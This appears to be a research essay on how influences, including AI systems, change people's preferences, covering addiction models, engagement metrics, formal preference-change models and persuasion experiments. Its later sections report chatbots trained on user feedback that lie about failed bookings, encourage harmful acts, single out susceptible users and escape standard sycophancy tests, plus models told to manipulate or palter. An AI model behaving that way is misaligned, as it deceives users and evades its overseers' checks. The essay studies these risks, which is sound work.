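| Go to a party and drink | 10 | 100% | −8 |
| Go to a party and try not to drink | 10 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Stay at home and try not to drink | 8 | 20% | 4.4 |
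| Enter rehabilitation | 3 | 0% | 3 |

She stays at home. Now suppose a drinks company works out when she is most tempted and sends advertisements to her phone, raising her chance of drinking at home that week to 35%. Staying at home is now worth only 1.7, so she enters rehabilitation. She is 1.4 units worse off, although nobody lied to her or raised a price. Because she drinks nothing, the harm can't be detected from a record of her drinking.

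On this account, cold choices, unlike hot ones, are good evidence of what people want. An influence can harm people by exposing them to cues or making them more sensitive to cues. Bernheim and Rangel therefore support limits on advertising, and they warn that taxes can backfire by taking money from people who will buy the drug anyway. Companies can use the same knowledge. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* develops a later model of this kind and offers it as a guide to designing advertising strategies as well.

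Even a choice made in a cold state can be worrying. Bernheim and Rangel simulated a drug like heroin, with up to an 80% chance of unwanted use each week. Moderately addicted users mostly tried to avoid the drug or entered rehabilitation, but the most heavily addicted used it intentionally and rarely tried to avoid it. Using it may be the best option they have left, so an economist who looked only at that choice would miss whatever led them to that point.

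### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel admit they know of no objective way to identify mistakes from consumption records alone, because someone can always say that people prefer whatever they choose. They suggest comparing intentions with actions, for instance by counting how many people who decide to quit smoking start again within a week. But a smoker who relapses may have changed her mind, as Neil Levy thinks relapsing drinkers usually do.

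"Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009) proposes a method that doesn't require a theory of true preferences. An economist first collects a person's choices under many conditions, such as different times of day or different wordings. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available. Finley chooses bed in the morning and videos at eleven at night, so the method can't rank the two. To rank more options, the economist discards choices made under conditions where there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The pedestrian's step into the road is an obvious candidate.

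The objection is that calling a condition suspect already assumes a theory of autonomy. Finley is better off in bed if the choice at eleven is suspect, but the morning choice might be the suspect one, because Finley had forgotten how good the videos are. We could discard the late choice because Finley would disown it (the endorsement test), because tiredness makes Finley less responsive to reasons (the reasons test), or because the company designed the feed to produce it (the history test). We have to choose between these tests before we can use the method to decide what is better for Finley.

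Bernheim and Rangel's best reply is that a choice should be suspect only when the person gets the facts wrong. This test works for the pedestrian and for a drug user whose brain forecasts too much pleasure. It works less well for people who know what they are doing, or who care about something other than pleasure, as a mountaineer does. It is also little help in judging a new taste. Bernheim and Rangel themselves put musical tastes at the end of the spectrum where we should trust people's choices, and their method gives no reason to make an exception of Elsa's love of jazz.

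Bernheim and Rangel want a high scientific threshold before anyone treats a choice as a mistake. If officials may overrule choices in the name of people's "true" interests, they could also overrule the choice of an unpopular book or religion. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder because it departed from a norm, without evidence that anyone's decision-making had gone wrong.

Robert Sugden thinks the search for true preferences is misguided. He argued in 2016, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, that economists who correct for mistakes imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, a man in a cafeteria takes whichever dessert is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may still feel like cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. He has made no error of reasoning, so removing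 errors would not uncover a hidden preference.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are consistent. On this view, a company does harm when it closes off options, for example by making a subscription hard to cancel. Sugden's criticism is persuasive for desserts but weaker for addiction, where many people say they are making a mistake even as they make it. His alternative would also do little for Elsa if the cult left her free to leave but changed her so that she never wanted to.

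### Why engagement misleads

Online platforms apply revealed preference on an enormous scale when they treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want. In "The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan show why this evidence can mislead even a platform that wants its users to be happy. They model a user with an impulsive side, which takes the next item if it is tempting, and a reflective side, which judges whether the time is well spent. A long session could mean that the items were worth the user's time, or that they kept the impulsive side in control.

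The platform cannot tell from viewing time whether users value the feed or are merely tempted by it. If it makes the feed more tempting, engagement may rise while users become worse off, at least until they decide, on reflection, to avoid the app altogether. Similarly, a host who judges party food by how fast it disappears would mistake the temptation of salted peanuts for a sign that guests value them. Training systems to maximise engagement makes the problem worse.

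In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. Asking people is an imperfect way to learn what they prefer, though. Bernheim and Rangel note that pornography accounts for a large share of internet use but few people publicly admit to enjoying it.

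### Paying people to put down their phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much social media use people would choose to avoid. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments independently of each other.

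A quarter of participants could earn a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day, a fall of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. The temporary cut therefore reduced later use, as models of habit predict.

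Participants learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. In Becker and Murphy's model, people who know they will soon cut down should start at once, because a smaller habit would make cutting down easier. Participants did little or none of this, and their response was about 12% as large as it would be with full foresight. Yet they correctly predicted how long the effects of the bonus would last. They seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but not to have acted on that knowledge.

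The other treatment let 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so most people could not cancel it as soon as it became inconvenient. Limits were optional, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. When offered payment to give up the feature for three weeks, participants wanted $4.20 on average.

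To estimate the total effect of temptation, the researchers assumed that a person planning ahead values using the apps for a time x at u(x), but at the moment of choice acts as if the value were u(x) + γx, where γ measures temptation. They assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which makes 22 minutes a day a cautious estimate of its direct effect. Giving in to temptation also strengthens the habit, which leads to further use. Including this further use, they estimated that self-control problems caused 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

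The 31% estimate depends on a simplified model, and the volunteers were not typical of American adults. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, although the effect of the limits stayed fairly steady as conditions changed. A greater limitation for judging influence is that nobody varied the design of the apps. The estimate measures how much people used the apps against their own plans, and part of that use could come from boredom or existing habits. To find out how much a platform contributed, researchers would need to randomly vary features such as autoplay and see whether γ changed.

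Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the experiment, emphasise that self-control problems affected participants to different degrees, adding less than ten minutes to daily use for 22% of them and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. People can also overuse a product and still gain from it overall. Both treatments reduced self-reported signs of addiction, but the effects on well-being were small and came mainly from better concentration.

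More recent work suggests that individual self-control is only part of the problem. In a 2025 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students would need to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would pay about $28 for everyone at their university to leave together. A student could endorse being on TikTok, given that her friends are there, and still wish that it didn't exist. Neither her viewing time nor her use of time limits would reveal that wish.

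### Setting a limit as a sign of disapproval

Someone who locks an app after thirty minutes is acting on what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, because she wants to prevent her desire to keep watching from determining what she does. The lock is better evidence of that volition than a survey answer because she gives something up by setting it. It is also more precise, since it shows that she accepts the first half hour and rejects the rest, whereas if asked whether she approves of the desire, she would have to give one answer for both.

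We can infer much less when someone sets no limit. In Allcott and colleagues' model, people buy limits because of the temptation they expect to feel, which may be less than they actually feel. A completely naive user would pay nothing for a limit, however strong her temptation. Participants who had neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 4% on average, even after being reminded of their recent use of the apps. Allcott and colleagues also suggest that adolescents may not want limits because they may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them.

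The demand for limits also depends on how people are asked. In the experiment, the survey guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and 89% of those offered the feature set one. The tools built into phones and apps are rarely used, partly because they are hard to find in menus. Some people may also set limits just to please a researcher or because they are confused. Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that many people took up contracts to go to the gym more, and that many also took up contracts to go less. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that those who used the limits most also reported more signs of addiction. This is a good answer, but a researcher could check it by also offering people a way to commit to more screen time.

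People who want to use an app less may still refuse a strict limit in case they need the app in an emergency. To study this, researchers in one experiment randomly varied how long people had to wait before extending a limit, from no delay to twenty minutes, and gave some people no way to extend it. If a craving fades quickly, even a two-minute wait could let someone decide more calmly while still allowing them to extend the limit. Most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately, so an override might reflect a change of mind or just the temptation the limit was meant to control.

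Demand for limits is therefore more useful for measuring disapproval than endorsement, which it measures poorly. Even disapproval needs checking, because Elsa might gladly pay for a device that stopped her from phoning her family. But if many of Finley's fellow users set the app to close at eleven and kept that setting for months, the company could not fairly cite their viewing on other nights as proof that they wanted to stay up.

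## Formal models of AI that changes preferences

Becker and Murphy's model of addiction and most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences are fixed. The training methods represent what a person wants with a single reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and train the system to score highly. In the 2024 model by Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, a system's actions can change the reward function that scores those same actions.

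### A reward function that can change

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. At each step t, the world is in a state s_t, the system takes an action a_t, and the world moves to a new state s_{t+1}. A reward function R scores this transition. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

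Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers whatever affects how the person would score an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). A transition rule, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person. An action can therefore move someone to a new θ, whose reward function may give the same action a different score.

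The model groups preferences with beliefs and moods because current methods of learning reward functions from people's behaviour cannot separate them. A change in θ may therefore be only a change in belief or mood, not in what a person cares about for its own sake.

If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system should presumably follow it. Often no such policy exists, so somebody has to decide which reward function counts. Writing a single reward function that takes θ as an input does not avoid this decision, because its designer must still choose whether to score an action by the person's preferences before or after the change.

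### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary outlook.

| Bob's cognitive state | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

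Suppose Bob scores each step by the outlook he has when it begins. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that maximizes the total score over three or more steps will therefore change Bob's outlook and keep it changed, although he strongly objected at the start.

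The same reasoning applies well beyond Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about people with two possible reward functions, where the change from one to the other is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

A critic might say that if ordinary Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should become more negative as the horizon lengthens, until influencing him no longer gives the higher total. But then Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this indefinitely. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is hard to establish even for one person at two times.

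### Eight answers to whose scores count

The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might give the system. Most sum R_θ over all steps and differ only in which θ they use. Several closely resemble tests from the debate about autonomy.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it resembles | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, or "real-time" | θ_t, the person at each step | Endorsement at the time | Influence |
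| Final | θ_H, the person at the end | Endorsement afterwards | Influence |
| Initial | θ_0, the person at the start | History test, as consent in advance | Lock-in |
| Natural | Each θ, weighted by its chance of arising at that step if the system did nothing | History test, with the influencer removed | Influence that those preferences happen to favour |
| Constrained present | θ_t, but the system may not alter how θ develops | History test at its strictest | Inaction |
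| Myopic | θ_t, for the current step only | A ban on planning to change people | Influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | θ*, which the designer selects | Idealised endorsement, or Wolf's ability to see what is good | Somebody must already know the right θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could reach | Endorsement by every version of the person | Inaction |

Recommender systems that learn from engagement come close to the present objective, because users click in whatever state the feed has put them in. The final objective is worse for Bob. Even with a horizon of one step, the system scores higher by changing him, because the new Bob rates the change at +100, while an unchanged Bob would have rated inaction at only +10. The parent who is glad of the adoption nudge also approves of it after being changed by it. Carroll and colleagues compare the final objective to the usual way of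 training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it and the chatbot may gain from flattering them.

The initial objective protects ordinary Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him that way, and will change him back if he recovers. This is lock-in, where a system holds a person to preferences they might otherwise have abandoned. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

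A cooking game shows how lock-in could stop someone from acquiring a taste. The player can put onions in pots or carry plates of finished soup, and comes to like whichever job they do. If the player initially prefers carrying plates, a robot that serves this initial preference has a reason to stop them from ever handling an onion, in case they enjoy it. A robot with the present objective has a reason to make the player prefer onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions is easier to please. It may block the plates until the player's preference changes.

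Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man also named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he hates it, scoring his life at −10 at every step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. The natural objective gives the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition without encouragement.

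The constrained objective avoids this by forbidding any effect on how preferences develop, but in most of the paper's examples that means the system can't do anything. A myopic system can't make long-term plans to change Bob's preferences, but it will still serve clickbait that pleases people now and disappoints them later. The privileged objective works if θ* is right, but choosing θ* is the problem the objective was supposed to solve. Candidates include the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster, or those left after removing their biases, as Gruber and Köszegi do with present bias.

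None of the eight objectives resembles the reasons, disclosure or exit test. Each specifies whose scores to add up, but none depends on whether Bob could still weigh evidence, knew what the system was doing, or could have stopped it. In his example, only the system can return him to his old outlook, so the case would fail Ammann's criterion whatever the scores were. The mathematics allows an objective to depend on everything that happened along the way, so it could include such facts, but someone would first have to record them.

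### When every version of a person agrees

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The attraction is that nobody has to define legitimate influence. A tutor may change a pupil's preferences if every pupil the child could become would score the lessons at least as highly as no lessons.

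The problem is that any version of a person can veto a policy by rating it worse than doing nothing. Ordinary Bob gives doing nothing a total score of 100 over ten steps. Showing him conspiracy theories even once would cut that total to −10, so he vetoes it. This veto seems right, but a version of a child who hates reading could also veto learning to read. Doing nothing always passes, because it is at least as good as itself, and it may be the only policy that passes when a person's possible selves disagree sharply.

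Unanimity can also permit too much. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so unanimity permits the policy. But the added worry lowers the score he gives his days from −1 to −5. The comparison leaves out this drop because each version's level of worry stays fixed whatever the assistant does.

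### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

The numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the effects of the actions, since Diana becomes tired again if the trainer does nothing. Yet many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no objective that uses only the mathematical structure can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has one correct verdict, it may be impossible to identify from the model alone. They leave open whether the nudge is right,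 because Diana may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

The model should include anything relevant to the verdict, and it is incomplete. For example, Diana, on the couch, may wish that she wanted to exercise, whereas ordinary Bob has no wish to want conspiracy theories. The model cannot represent this difference directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes but not changes from one reward function to another. The paper suggests adding such scores, which would bring in something like Frankfurt's second-order desires. But the system could then influence those scores too, and someone would still have to decide which other facts matter, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges and can switch them off.

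### Constraints on how preferences may change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences, and try to limit how this happens. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and represent beliefs separately. Their system maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of events, subject to five conditions.

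| Condition | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of preference do not stay in serious conflict | Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person would not much prefer that things had gone differently | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Preferences do not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have left them | Σ Δ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every step |
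| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences do not grow | Expected error at t+1 ≤ error at t |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | None given |

D_coh measures conflict between the layers, and γ reduces the weight of distant conflict. D_refl measures regret, and Δ_t measures how far the person's expected preferences are from those under the baseline. Designers have to choose the limits ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max.

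The endorsement condition uses θ_T, the person's preferences at the end, so it still has the problem of instilled endorsement. Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets, and neither does Elsa if her cult has thoroughly indoctrinated her. A system could even meet the condition by making people less inclined to regret anything. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring endorsement over a period instead. If the period began before the change, ordinary Bob could object, but so could tired Diana, and the condition would start to share ParetoUD's problem.

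Distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence therefore depends mostly on the other four conditions. Coherence helps little, because a cult can remove a person's inner conflicts, while Daniel spent weeks torn between wanting to love jazz and wanting to sleep through it. Bounded influence would rule out an overnight change like Beth's, but it limits only the size and speed of a change. It can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because both are the same in those respects, and a cult that worked slowly could stay within the limit.

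The epistemic integrity condition does better because it can separate two cases that the original model could not. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. The condition does not cover Elsa's love of jazz, which does not depend on a factual error. The empowerment condition protects her only weakly, even though the cult took away her control, which is the kind of harm the condition seems meant to prevent. It is strictest when the system is unsure what someone wants, and a single-minded convert is easy to predict. It would protect Elsa better if it applied however confident the system was, which would bring it close to the exit test.

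Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their conditions are normative choices and that others are possible. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence, and suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. Varying the baseline is sensible, but the choice then determines much of the verdict. For example, the verdict on Ruth's companion would be very different if the baseline were an evening alone rather than an evening with her choir.

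### Chatbots that trained on thumbs-up

Bob, Diana and Charlie have two or three cognitive states each. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for the same incentives in real language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained it to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up.

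Within a few rounds the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings tested. It encouraged simulated therapy clients who wanted to use drugs or steal, and it agreed with political views, however extreme. When a flight booking failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded. In the setting closest to Bob's, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the therapy setting, by contrast, it mostly exploited desires the users already had.

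In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy clients rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these clients from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the information did not describe them as gullible.

Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no change after the harmful training, and any differences disappeared when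 only 2% of clients were susceptible.

The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful behavior. The results therefore show what a model can learn in training if some people give such feedback, but not how many people do. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training on longer ones was too unstable to test whether a longer horizon makes the problem worse, as it does for Bob.

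A milder version of the problem soon reached real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, in effect relying on their present preferences.

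*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test of three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million real prompts. Versions trained to attract "Love" reactions got more of them, but the most heavily trained one began ending conversations for no good reason. In the simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win over an audience raised social media engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

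Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. The change in the rate of agreement is

p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ is the share of the original model's replies that agree, and p₀ is the share that do not. Each reply has a weight e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. The average weight is m₁ for replies that agree, m₀ for those that do not, and Z for all replies. Suppose that every agreeing reply earns 0.2 more than every other reply, and β is 5. Training would then raise a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 73%, but from 2% to only about 5%. A small bias in the reward therefore increases agreement most when the original model often gave both kinds of reply.

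Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the rate from rising during training. This penalty works for false beliefs, if someone can identify them, but not for tastes.

The newest evidence suggests that human ratings contribute less to AI models' tendency to agree with users than many researchers had thought. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of ratings. In each, they subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But when users of the public site Chatbot Arena made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim,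 it was −2.3 points in the ratings collected to represent diverse values across five countries, so the preference for agreement depends greatly on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This effect is far milder than the targeting in the 2024 simulations, but it means that a test without profiles can miss some of the inappropriate agreement that users with profiles will see. Averaging across users can hide even more. If a chatbot misled only a susceptible 2% of its users, in nine out of ten of their conversations, it would mislead users in 1.8% of all conversations, assuming everyone used it equally often. A developer would have to test the chatbot on people like those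 2% to find the problem.

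## Randomised experiments with persuasive and companion AI

Simulated users can show what a chatbot might learn to do, but finding out whether it changes people requires experiments with them. Most such trials randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to a comparison group that has no persuasive conversation. A later difference between the groups is then very likely due to the conversation. Random assignment lets researchers estimate how people would have turned out otherwise, which nobody can observe for a single person. But most trials measure only how much people changed, not whether they changed for good reasons.

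### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

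The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It moved them 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The models' evidence became less accurate as they offered more of it, even though offering evidence sounds like rational persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to rely on information, and only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told another model to fabricate evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

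These measurements bear on the reasons test only indirectly, because they describe the reasons people received, not how people handled them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, address the test more directly. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, comparing AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

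Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, though accurate ones should have moved people more if they were responding to the quality of the reasons. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. This does not show that the participants were bad at weighing evidence, since nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and it can be sensible to trust a source that is usually right. The pace may have been the problem. The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to think of objections. A trial could test this by giving some participants a day to look things up before they answered.

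Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 trials, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the second team re-contacted its participants five to ten months after their conversations about political issues. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading doesn't show that the original influence was illegitimate, because people also forget good arguments.

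The AI also changed what people did with real money. Participants in the last experiment could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The trial's main results do not show whether donors were glad they gave, though many may have been.

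### Equal shifts towards truth and falsehood

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The position the model argued for was almost always true, which limits how reassuring the result is about AI persuasion. A follow-up paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories.

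The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The shifts were similar in size in both directions, so size alone does not indicate which group the chatbot misled.

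Participants' opinions of the chatbot would not have helped either. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger, said they had learned more new information, and showed a larger increase in trust in AI.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made a large difference. It then raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points when asked to promote it and lowered belief by 11.0 points when asked to argue against it. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against it. But even when it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Iago misled Othello in a similar way with a real handkerchief. Checking that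 each of an AI's claims is accurate is therefore not enough to show that it persuaded people fairly.

In the last experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by between 16 and 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions.

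The follow-up also measured how people responded to a correction. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, an AI told participants in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants could still respond to counter-evidence, which counts in their favour on the reasons test, but the chatbot's original influence did badly on the disclosure test. Because the correction combined news of the deception with fresh arguments, the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds. The correction also came immediately, before participants had time to live with the new belief or repeat it to friends.

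In the last experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims the chatbot had made while arguing against a theory, and this time the chatbot's effect survived. A measure of legitimacy should be able to detect this kind of difference, which could not be seen from the size of the original shift. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because rebutting a bad argument for a false theory usually supplies evidence against the theory, while correcting a bad argument against it leaves the theory just as false.

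### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures what the influencer does separately from its effect on the person. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this definition, the process of manipulation is always somewhat harmful, because it fails to respect the person's ability to think for themselves. The outcome is also harmful if the manipulation works and the resulting change is bad for the person.

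The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About two-thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, while the model pursued a hidden aim, such as winning their support for a policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the aim and an instruction not to deceive anyone. The remaining third of participants read cards that favoured one side.

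In the policy conversations, the researchers checked the model's replies for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when they had told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both generally did better than the cards. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. In the health conversations, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards.

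Using more manipulative tactics therefore does not reliably make a model more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

Separating attempts from effects helps to judge legitimacy, but the measure of effects includes everyone who changed, even those who accepted a good argument. The trial therefore cannot show how many people the model manipulated. To find out, researchers could intercept the model's replies and remove the manipulative tactics from a random half, leaving the arguments unchanged.

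In a smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of people's decisions. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one option the researchers designed to be best and three they considered harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to either a neutral assistant or one that secretly promoted a harmful option.

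In the emotional problems, people shifted to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the shopping problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistant. For the neutral one, the paper gives 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made little difference, which fits DeepMind's finding.

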